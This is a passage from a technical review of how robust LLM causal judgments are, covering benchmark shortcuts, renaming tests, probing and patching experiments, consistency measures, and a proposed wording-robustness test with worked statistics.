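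Clarke, Karn and colleagues found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that newer reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, but they doubt that this reflects causal reasoning. A model can answer many questions about whether one variable raises the chance of another just by comparing the first two probabilities. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% accuracy across all question types using only superficial features of the text. Removing the background and the description of the causal graph lowered five leading models' scores by at most 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data, but they cannot check because the data is not public.

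Comparing two probabilities gives the correct causal answer if nothing else influences both variables. Whether that condition holds depends on the graph, so a model that ignores the graph is right only by luck or through a reasonable default assumption.

This also limits what a renaming test can show. A model can answer by comparing 42% with 66%, without using the words "coffee" and "alarm" or the causal structure, and renaming would then leave its answers unchanged. So while a drop in performance under clean renaming is evidence that a model relied on the names, stable answers are not evidence that it used the causal structure. According to Clarke and colleagues, CLadder had itself replaced nouns with nonsense words and found essentially no change in performance.

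### When the nouns carry the answer

The losses were much larger on CRASS and e-CARE, two benchmarks that do not supply probabilities. CRASS questions are about what would have happened if some detail of a situation had been different, and e-CARE questions are about everyday causes and effects. Neither benchmark comes with a list of variables, so Caliper replaces every noun.

| Benchmark | Models | Familiar nouns | Placeholders | Loss |
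|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS | 4 smaller | 74.8 | 47.8 | 27.0 |
| CRASS | 9 larger | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 4 smaller | 68.3 | 57.2 | 11.1 |
| e-CARE | 9 larger | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.1 |

The averages for the smaller models leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to every question.

These figures are weaker evidence of a reasoning failure, because the nouns can carry the knowledge that the question tests. Suppose a glass falls on a stone floor and breaks, and the question is what would have happened if it had fallen on a pillow. The answer depends on pillows being soft. After Caliper's replacement, X1 falls on an X2 X3 and breaks, and a person couldn't say what would have happened if it had fallen on X4.

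Models also made more errors when Caliper replaced more nouns. On e-CARE, models that had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer about 21% of the time when it replaced up to two nouns, and 37% when it replaced eight or more. The models may have relied on familiar words, or the questions may have lost essential information. Verbs and adjectives must still have supplied some clues, since the larger models got 62% of the four-option CRASS questions right without any nouns.

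### Missing answers and unexpressed answers

When a model gives a wrong answer to a complete question, it may never have worked out the right one, or the right answer may be present in its internal state without determining what it writes. If the answer is present, a different answer format or a little training may be enough to bring it out, but if it is missing, the model needs knowledge or skills it doesn't have.

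Researchers look for unexpressed answers with a probe. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples without changing the language model.

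Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, applied this method to 80 CLadder questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer follows the evidence, as it did in the stories that contradicted GPT-4o's knowledge. They fitted probes on ordinary CLadder questions and tested them on these 80. Across nine open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes were right 97% to 100% of the time, while the models' own yes/no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the causal direction but fail to express it in their yes/no answers.

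The two numbers may measure different things, so the gap of about 50 percentage points between them may be less striking than it looks. Ding and Zhang paired every question about whether one event causes another with its reverse, and they concede that the label the probe learned is partly confounded with the format of the question. A probe could, for example, detect whether the question names the two events in the same order as the evidence does, rather than which event causes the other.

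The probe may be detecting something this simple, since it worked almost perfectly even on the smallest model, and in Qwen2.5-7B it reached 99% on ordinary questions after only 4 of the 28 layers. The probe and yes/no scores probably cover different sets of questions, with the reversed questions included only in the probe scores. Several probe scores are 0.994, which is possible with 160 answers (159 right) but not with 80.

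Ding and Zhang ran a better-controlled test with six types of problem, 24 of each. Some described a direct cause, and others only a correlation or a common cause. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B was right every time, which is good evidence that the hidden state reflects more than the presence of causal words. But the model's own answers were also right every time, so the test found no cases where the hidden state contained a correct answer that the model failed to give.

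The probe's accuracy also depended on the wording. Ding and Zhang phrased the questions in five ways, including the passive voice and Chinese. A probe fitted and tested on the same phrasing was right at least 95% of the time. When the two phrasings differed, average accuracy fell to 67%, and a probe fitted on the passive got only 50% on the original phrasing. If the probe had found a general representation of causal direction, it should have worked across phrasings.

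Changing the answer format helped much more. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 26% of the questions that contradict common sense when it answered "yes" or "no", and on 99% when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. But the correct arrow was always option A, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. A preference for A can't be the whole explanation, because the model was right less than 40% of the time when option A was "Yes, c causes e". Shuffling the order of the arrows would show how much a preference for A contributed to the 99%.

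### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation on the hidden state can recover a label for the kinds of question researchers tested. It doesn't show that the label means what they intend, or that the model uses the information. Ding and Zhang also fitted control probes to random labels. These averaged only 64% to 69%, so a probe's capacity to memorize doesn't explain the 97% they got with the real labels. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only superficial features of the same questions would be more informative, since Clarke and colleagues' random forest did well on CLadder without any language model.

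To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the hidden state and check how the answer changes. Ding and Zhang removed the direction they had identified from a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B. This erased 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and its reverse, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing, so the model seems to use that direction to tell the two questions apart. However, adjusting the hidden state along the same direction did not reliably change the model's yes/no answers.

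They also tried activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and inserted the hidden state from an ordinary question that it had answered correctly. The model then got 57% right, compared with 31% when the state came from a random question. This is weak evidence that the model had knowledge it wasn't expressing, because the copied state came from the last layer, just before the model produces its answer, so the model was largely repeating the other question's answer. There were also only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer made it correct.

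### Training on both wordings

Yu tried to close the gap between familiar names and placeholders by training, in order to learn what had caused it. The method, Vernier, uses 1,500 CLadder questions, each in its original and renamed versions. It adds a small set of trainable parameters to a model, leaves the others unchanged and minimizes a loss with three parts:

loss = error on the original + error on the renamed version + disagreement between the two

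The disagreement is zero when both versions give "yes" the same probability. It averages two measurements, each of which takes one version's probabilities, p, as the reference for the other's, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in the original and 0.6 in the renamed version, the two measurements are about 0.23 and 0.31, for an average of 0.27.

The table gives results on 200 CLadder questions that were not in the training set, and on samples of 200 questions from CRASS and e-CARE, which Yu did not use for training. Accuracy is in percent, and losses from renaming are in percentage points.

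| Model | CLadder, familiar names | CLadder, placeholders | Loss on CRASS | Loss on e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 → 86.8 | 54.5 → 89.3 | 34.0 → 24.8 | 23.0 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5 → 95.5 | 58.0 → 95.0 | 27.0 → 19.7 | 21.5 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.5 → 97.0 | 58.5 → 96.5 | 27.5 → 22.5 | 19.5 → 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 → 94.5 | 51.5 → 94.8 | 40.5 → 31.3 | 24.0 → 17.8 |
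| Phi-3-mini | 58.5 → 55.0 | 54.0 → 55.0 | 30.0 → 29.0 | 20.5 → 18.5 |

Most of the improvement came from training the model on both the original and renamed versions. When Yu left out the disagreement term, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 88.5% with familiar names and 87.5% with placeholders. Training only on the original version raised these scores to 85.0% and 75.5%, so a gap of 9.5 points remained. On the full set of 274 CRASS questions, renaming lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 18.2 points without the disagreement term and by 23.4 points with it.

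Yu interprets the results as evidence that the renamed questions still contained the information needed to answer them, but that the model used it differently. The CLadder scores support this only weakly. Before training, the models scored not far above chance even with familiar names, so they showed little ability that renaming could have kept them from using. After training, they scored far higher on both versions than they had on either one before, which means they had learned something new about solving CLadder questions.

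They may have learned the patterns that Clarke and colleagues describe. Four models in that study, including Llama 3.1 8B, exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions. Patterns that depend on the numbers work equally well with any variable names, so learning them would also close the gap.

CRASS is a better test because it contains no probabilities to compare. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on renamed CRASS questions rose from 50.5% to 62.2%, so the model had learned something more general about placeholders. The larger Qwen models improved little or not at all on e-CARE.

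### Where the training failed

Phi-3-mini closed the CLadder gap mainly by getting worse on the original questions. The method also failed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Yu trained, which has 1.5 billion parameters, while the 3-billion-parameter version reached 88% on both wordings. Size alone does not determine whether the method works, since Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters. Gemma-2-2B improved on both wordings, but its internal representations of the two did not become clearly more alike.

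Mistral-7B scored at least 98% on both versions of CLadder, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. Gentler training prevented most of this loss but left the model at about 60% on CLadder, close to its starting score.

Even a successful model could be sensitive to the choice of placeholder names. Yu trained Qwen2.5-14B using the variable names X1 and X2, then tested it with names such as VAR_A and VAR_B. Renaming the variables lowered its score by 14.5 points, compared with 8.5 points before training.

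### Looking for the answer inside the model

Yu also used a probe, but to identify which of 12 groups of variable names a question used rather than its correct answer. Yu fitted the probe on the original questions and tested it on the renamed ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B raised the probe's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.5%, and accuracy also rose for the two larger Qwen models. Training therefore had not closed the gap by making the model discard the story's content.

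Unsurprisingly, some of this content survives renaming, because the surrounding words remain. A reader who sees "set the X3" and "ringing X3" can guess that X3 is an alarm. But the reader can't tell from this alone whether the alarm is more likely to ring or stay silent, so this probe can't show that the model had the right answer before training.

Activation patching tested the models' answers more directly. Yu took the hidden state at the last token of an original question, about four-fifths of the way through the layers, and copied it into the run on the renamed version. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B then gave the same answer as for the original question 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the state came from a random question. Its accuracy on the renamed questions rose from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to its 61.5% on the originals. For Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, the answers matched at least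 98% of the time.

This shows that the hidden state at that point largely determines the answer. It doesn't show that the model had computed the right answer in the run with renamed variables, because the copied state came from the run with familiar names. The experiment would give the same result even if the model had computed no answer in the renamed run.

A stricter test is to recover the answer from the renamed run alone. Yu fitted transformations that convert the hidden states of renamed questions into those of the originals, then tested them on new questions. The best one reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss on CLadder from 8.0 to 5.0 points, but none reduced Qwen2.5-14B's. Yu concludes that the difference between the two hidden states varies from question to question, so no fixed correction can repair it. The transformations would also fail if the model never computed the answer to the renamed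 question, because the hidden states would not contain it.

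## Why repeated agreement and high confidence do not show robustness

A model that applies the same shortcut every time will give the same answer whenever someone repeats a question, often with high confidence, but it can still change that answer when the wording changes. Researchers use "consistency" for several kinds of agreement, and only agreement across wordings tests for this weakness.

### Three kinds of consistency

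Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) use "consistency" in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to mean agreement among many answers sampled from a model for the same prompt. Allein and colleagues call a model self-consistent if it affirms a causal link that it generated earlier. Consistency across wordings means that the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning.

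Suppose a model always takes the event mentioned first as the cause. It passes two of the three tests:

| Kind of consistency | Test | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over repeated samples | Ask "Does heavy rain cause flooding?" ten times | "Yes" ten times |
| With its own earlier claim | Have it write "heavy rain → flooding", then ask the same question | "Yes" |
| Across wordings | Also ask "Is flooding caused by heavy rain?" | "Yes" to the active question, "no" to the passive |

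A model can affirm its own claim just by using the same association when it writes a causal link and when it judges it. Allein and colleagues inferred confidence from such "yes" answers, not from probabilities, so a "yes" with a probability of 0.51 counted as much as one with 0.99. The same models could therefore be "confident" and still change their answers when a claim was put in the passive voice.

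Agreement across wordings doesn't show robustness either, because a model that answers "yes" to everything passes all three tests. When Yu trained Phi-3-mini on both familiar names and placeholders with the usual settings, it soon gave the same output to every question.

### What repetition misses

Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.95 for one wording of a causal question and 0.10 for a paraphrase. It favours "yes" with 0.95 confidence for the first wording and "no" with 0.90 confidence for the paraphrase. Anyone who saw only one of these answers would think it was reliable.

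To measure how much the answers vary, count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and pick one of the two wordings at random each time. If p is the probability of "yes" for a given wording, the variance of the answers has two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) measures the variation among repeated answers to the same wording, and the variance of p measures the variation between wordings.

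| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Within wordings | (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 2 | 0.069 |
| Between wordings | ((0.95 − 0.10) / 2)² | 0.181 |
| Total | 0.525 × 0.475 | 0.249 |

About 72% of the variance is between wordings, so repeating a single wording cannot reveal it. Averaging 100 answers to one wording would shrink the within-wording variance from 0.069 to less than 0.001 but leave the between-wording variance at 0.181. (The parts add up to the total before rounding.)

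This calculation makes sense only if the wordings mean the same thing. For a similar analysis, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the task, content and answer format to stay the same in every version of a prompt. If the paraphrases included a reversed question, even a perfect model would show a large variance between wordings. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks and adds a third part for the difficulty of the questions. It treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound, because the estimate can include some of the randomness in a model's answers.

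Agreement over repeated samples also depends on the temperature setting. If a model gives "yes" a probability of p at temperature 1, and "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability at temperature T is:

p(T) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.98. A model that only slightly favours "yes" will then answer "yes" almost every time, so near-unanimous agreement may reflect the low temperature more than the model's knowledge.

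### Voting over repeated answers

Repeated sampling became popular as a way to improve answers. Wang and colleagues had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer:

chosen answer = the answer a with the largest Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer in sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if aᵢ equals a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The idea was that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model calculated that the stops were 40 miles apart because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions used different steps to reach the correct answer of 25 miles.

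Voting across sampled answers raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that a model is uncertain.

Wrong answers to an arithmetic problem can differ from one another, but a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and a shortcut can lead every sample to it. If the model answers without written reasoning, as in most of the yes/no tests of rewording, majority voting can't improve on greedy decoding, because with enough samples it returns the more probable answer, which greedy decoding already picks.

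In the example with two wordings, a vote over five samples gives "yes" 99.9% of the time for the original and "no" 99.1% of the time for the paraphrase. Voting makes each answer more stable, but it also raises the chance that the two wordings get different answers from 86% to 99%.

Errors that persist across repeated samples are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

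Tan and colleagues then tested methods for detecting errors. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low score is partly due to the researchers selecting errors whose samples did not vary. The samples for some correct answers presumably did vary, which made those answers look more suspicious. A method based on the probability of the answer also did worse on the self-consistent errors, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.82 on the errors that varied.

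Consulting a second model helped. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A second model may help less with causal shortcuts, which different models could learn from similar text. For example, all nine models that Allein and colleagues tested gave inconsistent answers more often for reversed links than for forward ones.

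Training a model to give consistent answers can leave the same gap between wordings. R-Drop, one of the methods Yu compared with Vernier, runs each question through the model twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network, and trains the model to give matching answers. Yu applied it to Qwen2.5-7B using only the original CLadder questions. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 96.5% with familiar names, but only from 54.5% to 78.0% with placeholders, so the gap grew from 8.0 to 18.5 points. This was a single training run tested on 200 questions, but it is direct evidence that a model can become more consistent on one wording without becoming equally reliable on another.

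### Rephrasing the question

Changing the wording between samples can reveal variation that repeating the same wording does not. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that sampling answers across paraphrases improved calibration without reducing accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In the example with two wordings, pooling the answers gives "yes" a probability of 0.525, so the model no longer appears confident. Cox and colleagues also provide a measure of how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the wording. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) also estimates uncertainty by using each original question and nine paraphrases written by ChatGPT.

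Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad (2026), in *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, use rephrasing to work out which variables come before others in a causal order. For each pair, a language model rephrases a question such as "Is X a cause of Y?" several times and answers each version with "yes" or "no". The score for that direction is the share of "yes" answers:

C(X → Y) = number of "yes" answers / number of versions

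They call this a measure of self-consistency, although it compares answers to different wordings, not repeated samples of one prompt. A score of 0 also means complete agreement, since every answer was "no". The method scores the reversed question separately and draws an arrow in the direction that scores higher. If the scores are equal, it leaves the direction undecided.

Comparing the two directions partly protects against a position heuristic. If every question is in the active voice, a model that takes the first-mentioned event as the cause scores 1 in both directions, and the method draws no arrow. This protection fails if the two sets of questions contain different mixtures of active and passive. If four of the five questions are active in one direction and three of the five in the other, the same model would score 0.8 and 0.6, and the method would draw an arrow solely because of the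 choice of wordings.

Baldo and colleagues tested the method on 12 published causal graphs with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, at a temperature of 0.1. For four of the graphs, every order the method returned was correct. They also proved that the method always finds the true order if the true direction of every pair gets the higher score. But it is unclear whether a model's answers meet that condition, and a correct order does not show that a low score indicates an error.

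A method with a formal guarantee comes from Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%:

1. Give each possible answer a score of 1 minus its probability, so that a high score means a poor fit.
2. Combine the scores from several paraphrases by taking the average, a weighted average that favours paraphrases close to the original, or the worst score.
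3. Use questions with known answers to find a threshold that 90% of the correct answers' scores do not exceed.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. In the example with two wordings, the original gives "yes" a score of 0.05 and "no" a score of 0.95, so the set contains only "yes". The paraphrase alone gives a set with only "no". Averaging the scores over both wordings gives "yes" 0.475 and "no" 0.525, so the set contains both. That set doesn't answer the question, but it shows that the model's evidence for either answer is weak.

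On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, none specifically about causation, the sets contained the correct answer about as often as intended. They were up to two to four times smaller than sets based on the models' raw probabilities. Most of the reduction came from a small additional network that Xin and colleagues trained to predict the answer from the language model's hidden state. The paraphrases mainly made the results more stable under rewording.

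The guarantee holds on average over questions, so a particular question may still get different sets in different wordings. If users reword their questions but the questions used to set the threshold keep their original form, the guarantee also depends on the assumption that paraphrasing a paraphrase produces the same range of wordings as paraphrasing the original.

These methods can detect sensitivity only to the changes their paraphrases make. If a paraphrasing model always names X before Y, its ten versions of a question will never expose a position heuristic. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that its uncertainty estimates were mostly stable under ordinary paraphrases but not when the evidence was reordered. A test for causal questions should therefore deliberately vary the order of X and Y.

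### What confidence still reveals

A model's raw probabilities can be a poor guide to how uncertain it should be. In one test in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, where the correct uncertainty was known exactly, the uncertainty in the raw probabilities had almost no correlation with it (−0.001). Calibration raised the correlation to 0.74.

Confidence does carry some information about flips, however. Yu and Zhou took CLadder questions that models had answered correctly with familiar names, and compared those still answered correctly after Caliper replaced the names with placeholders to those then answered wrongly. For Qwen2.5-14B, confidence fell by an average of 0.025 when the answer stayed correct and by 0.135 when it became wrong. On interventional questions, confidence fell more when the answer became wrong in all five of the smaller models.

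A flip can leave confidence almost unchanged. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.10, confidence drops by only 0.05, because the model is now nearly as sure of "no". The average drop was larger, which suggests that many of the flips ended closer to a tie. In Yu and Zhou's three most extreme examples, confidence fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.527 and 0.547. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 would have exposed the problem in those examples, because the model would have given each of these new answers only slightly more than half the time.

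Yu and Zhou conclude that the models give these wrong answers with "conscious uncertainty" rather than at random. The probabilities show that the errors aren't random, but a lower probability is not evidence of awareness.

The drop in confidence is also of limited use as a warning, because anyone who measures it has asked the question in both wordings and can already see that the answer flipped. Someone who asks only once sees a single confidence level. To know whether that level can warn of a wrong answer, we would need to compare the model's confidence in wrong and correct answers to the renamed questions.

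### A limit on the number of flips

Yu's paper on Vernier includes a formula that relates flips to two quantities, the margin of the original answer and the disagreement between the wordings:

share of questions that flip ≤ √(2G) / γ

The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. With only "yes" and "no" to choose from, a confidence of 0.95 means a margin of 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. γ (gamma) is the minimum margin required on every original question. G is the disagreement term from Vernier's training, averaged over all questions.

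The formula holds because a rewording can change the answer only if it moves probability equal to at least half the margin from one answer to another. For example, if the probability of "yes" is 0.95, it has to fall by 0.45 to reach 0.50. A standard inequality limits how far probabilities can move for a given amount of disagreement, so if G is small, they can move that far on only a small share of questions.

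The table applies the formula to three hypothetical sets of questions. Within each set, every question has the same pair of probabilities.

| "Yes" in the original | "Yes" after rewording | γ | G | Upper limit on flips | Actual flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 200% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.19 | 232% | 100% |

A limit above 100% does not rule anything out. The last row has the same wide margin as the first, yet every answer flips. This can happen because the margin describes only the original wording. It measures how far the probability would have to move to flip the answer, so finding the actual change requires a comparison with the reworded question.

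In the middle row, the probabilities hardly change, but the answers are so close to a tie that a small shift reverses them. Even a few near-ties in a real set of questions would lower γ for the whole set and make the limit useless. Yu acknowledges this problem and relies instead on the accuracy results and the tests of the models' internal states.

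## How to measure the robustness of causal judgments

A robustness test measures whether a model's judgment about each pair of events stays the same when the causal question is worded in several ways. It has to separate the effect of wording from random variation, a general tendency to say "yes", and scoring mistakes. The test described here needs about 100 pairs, and anyone with access to a model can run it.

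### Choosing the pairs and questions

Causation should run only one way in each pair, as it does with lightning and thunder. At least three people should independently answer "Does lightning cause thunder?" and "Does thunder cause lightning?", and only pairs on which they all agree should be kept. This removes pairs with feedback loops, which complicate Allein and colleagues' results. It also helps if the effect has no other important cause. Lightning is the only cause of thunder, so nobody has a reason to say yes to "Does lightning cause thunder?" and hesitate over "Is thunder caused by lightning?"

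| Question | Correct answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Does lightning cause thunder? | yes | Forward, active |
| Is thunder caused by lightning? | yes | Forward, passive |
| Does thunder cause lightning? | no | Reversed, active |
| Is lightning caused by thunder? | no | Reversed, passive |
| Does lightning prevent thunder? | no | Changed meaning |
| Does thunder cause rust? | no | Unrelated events |

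The last four questions catch a model that always says "yes". In *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024), two prompts about causal direction pushed every model towards "yes" regardless of the sentence.

People should check the wordings as well as the pairs. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had one model paraphrase science questions for another and rejected paraphrases that were empty, unchanged or too short. Some of the paraphrases that passed still added or left out information. Fixed sentence patterns like those in the table avoid this problem because one person can read them all.

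Researchers should choose the pairs before checking whether a model's answers flip. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B reliably got right in some wordings but not in others. Such a set is useful for studying failures, but it can't show how common they are, and it biases comparisons with other models against Llama 3.1 8B.

Invented names control for familiarity. The prompt might state that on a distant planet, a wum always sets off a dax and a dax never sets off a wum, and then ask the four main questions about wums and daxes. Half of the prompts should mention the cause first and half the effect, because the order in the prompt could otherwise produce the result. A matching set gives the same kind of explanation with familiar names. If the flips are as common with invented names, memories of familiar sentences can't be the main reason for them. The questions about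 wums and daxes can also be asked without any explanation. They then have no correct answer, so a preference for the first-mentioned event would show how the model responds when it has no information about which event causes the other.

### Measuring the noise

Researchers should ask the model each question several times in separate conversations, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used a simple version of this design on 25 models that grade text. In one task, each model answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a statement was true. It received each statement four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction.

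Suppose that a model says "yes" with probability p in one wording and q in the other. Then:

- disagreement between wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- average disagreement between repeats = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)
- excess due to wording = (p − q)²

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another. Its answers differ 52% of the time between wordings and 48% of the time between repeats of the same wording, an excess of only 4 percentage points. If the same model always gave its more probable answer, its answers would never differ between repeats and would always differ between wordings, an excess of 100 points. Random variation can therefore hide sensitivity to wording.

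The gap between a model's agreement on repeats and its agreement on rewordings can shrink even as its verdicts vary more with wording, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found with Claude Haiku 4.5. When they called the model directly, its true/false verdicts matched on 100% of repeats and 95.6% of rewordings. When they ran it through agent software that sent items in batches of fifty, the figures were 91% and 90%. The gap fell from 4.4 points to 1, although verdicts differed between wordings more than twice as often. The researchers disregard results with less than 90% agreement on repeats, but that rule would not have excluded this one. Reporting both figures is safer than reporting only the difference.

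When a model's probabilities are available, using them is better than repeatedly sampling its answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that this removes sampling noise entirely for answers without written reasoning. The probabilities also show shifts too small to flip an answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this rounds the probabilities towards 0 or 1. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions would triple.

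*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) shows that random sampling can reduce agreement between a model's ratings about as much as rewording the prompt does. With an unchanged prompt and almost no randomness, the models' repeated ratings had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7 it fell to 0.39, close to the average of 0.40 across rewordings at the low temperature. Someone who tested the rewordings at 0.7 without also repeating the unchanged prompt could have blamed the wording for disagreement caused by sampling.

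Subasic and colleagues also gave the reworded instructions to ten people, who never rated the same item twice in a row under different instructions. Their kappa was 0.80, but the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so comparing it directly with the models' scores may exaggerate the gap. A human baseline is still worth having for causal questions because people may make some of the same flips as the models.

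### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose that a model answers the four main questions about 100 one-way pairs, where C is the cause and E the effect:

| Question | "Yes" answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does C cause E? | 90 | 90 |
| Is E caused by C? | 80 | 80 |
| Does E cause C? | 30 | 70 |
| Is C caused by E? | 55 | 45 |

Three comparisons summarize these counts. Each splits the four questions into two pairs and subtracts one pair's average "yes" rate from the other's.

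| Effect on "yes" answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rather than reversed direction | (90 + 80)/2 − (30 + 55)/2 | 42.5 points |
| True cause named first rather than second | (90 + 55)/2 − (80 + 30)/2 | 17.5 points |
| Passive rather than active | (80 + 55)/2 − (90 + 30)/2 | 7.5 points |

A perfect model would score 100, 0 and 0. The strategies that could explain Allein and colleagues' results would score differently:

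| Strategy | Direction | True cause first | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering by association ("yes" to everything) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misreading every passive | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Taking the first event as the cause when guessing | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Misreading passives only when the result is plausible | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The position heuristic can therefore affect the results in two ways. If it makes a model misread the passive, it increases the effect of naming the true cause first. If the model uses it only to guess, "yes" becomes less common in the passive. In the example, "yes" was slightly more common in the passive, so the model can't mainly be guessing from word order. It would fit the numbers better if the model sometimes misread passives, mostly when the result is plausible.

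The totals don't show which pairs changed. Suppose that the individual answers were as follows:

| Direction | "Yes" in both voices | Only in active | Only in passive | "No" in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 76 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Reversed | 25 | 5 | 30 | 40 |

The **flip rate** is the share of pairs whose answer changes between the active and passive voice. It is 18% for forward questions and 35% for reversed ones. The **signed flip rate** is the share of pairs that change from "no" to "yes" minus the share that change from "yes" to "no" when the question goes from active to passive. It would be near zero if flips were random, but it is −10 points for forward questions and +25 for reversed ones.

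**Cohen's kappa** corrects the agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated sets of answers with the same "yes" rates would produce. For the forward questions it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. The observed agreement is 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. For the reversed questions, the expected agreement is 0.48, the observed agreement is 0.65 and kappa is 0.33. The reversed answers flip almost twice as often as the forward ones, but by kappa they are no less consistent. Allein and colleagues' raw distances are not corrected for chance agreement either, so they could be misleading in the same way.

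Subasic and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. The models they tested gave identical ratings across rewordings more often on yes/no tasks than on tasks with longer scales (0.32 against 0.14), but Fleiss' kappa was lower on the yes/no tasks (0.21 against 0.28). However, kappa is undefined for a model that always says "yes", because expected agreement is then 1 and the formula becomes 0/0.

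Unlike kappa, **accuracy on the worst wording** depends on whether the answers are right. In the example it is 45%, for "Is C caused by E?", while the average over the four wordings is 71%. The strictest measure is the **share of pairs right on every wording**. In the example this share must lie between 16% and 40%, depending on how many of the 76 pairs with two correct forward answers are also among the 40 with two correct reversed answers. A model that always says "yes" scores 0 on both measures, and one that guesses at random gets about 6% of pairs right on all four wordings. Adding wordings can lower the share but not raise it, so comparisons between models need the same set of wordings.

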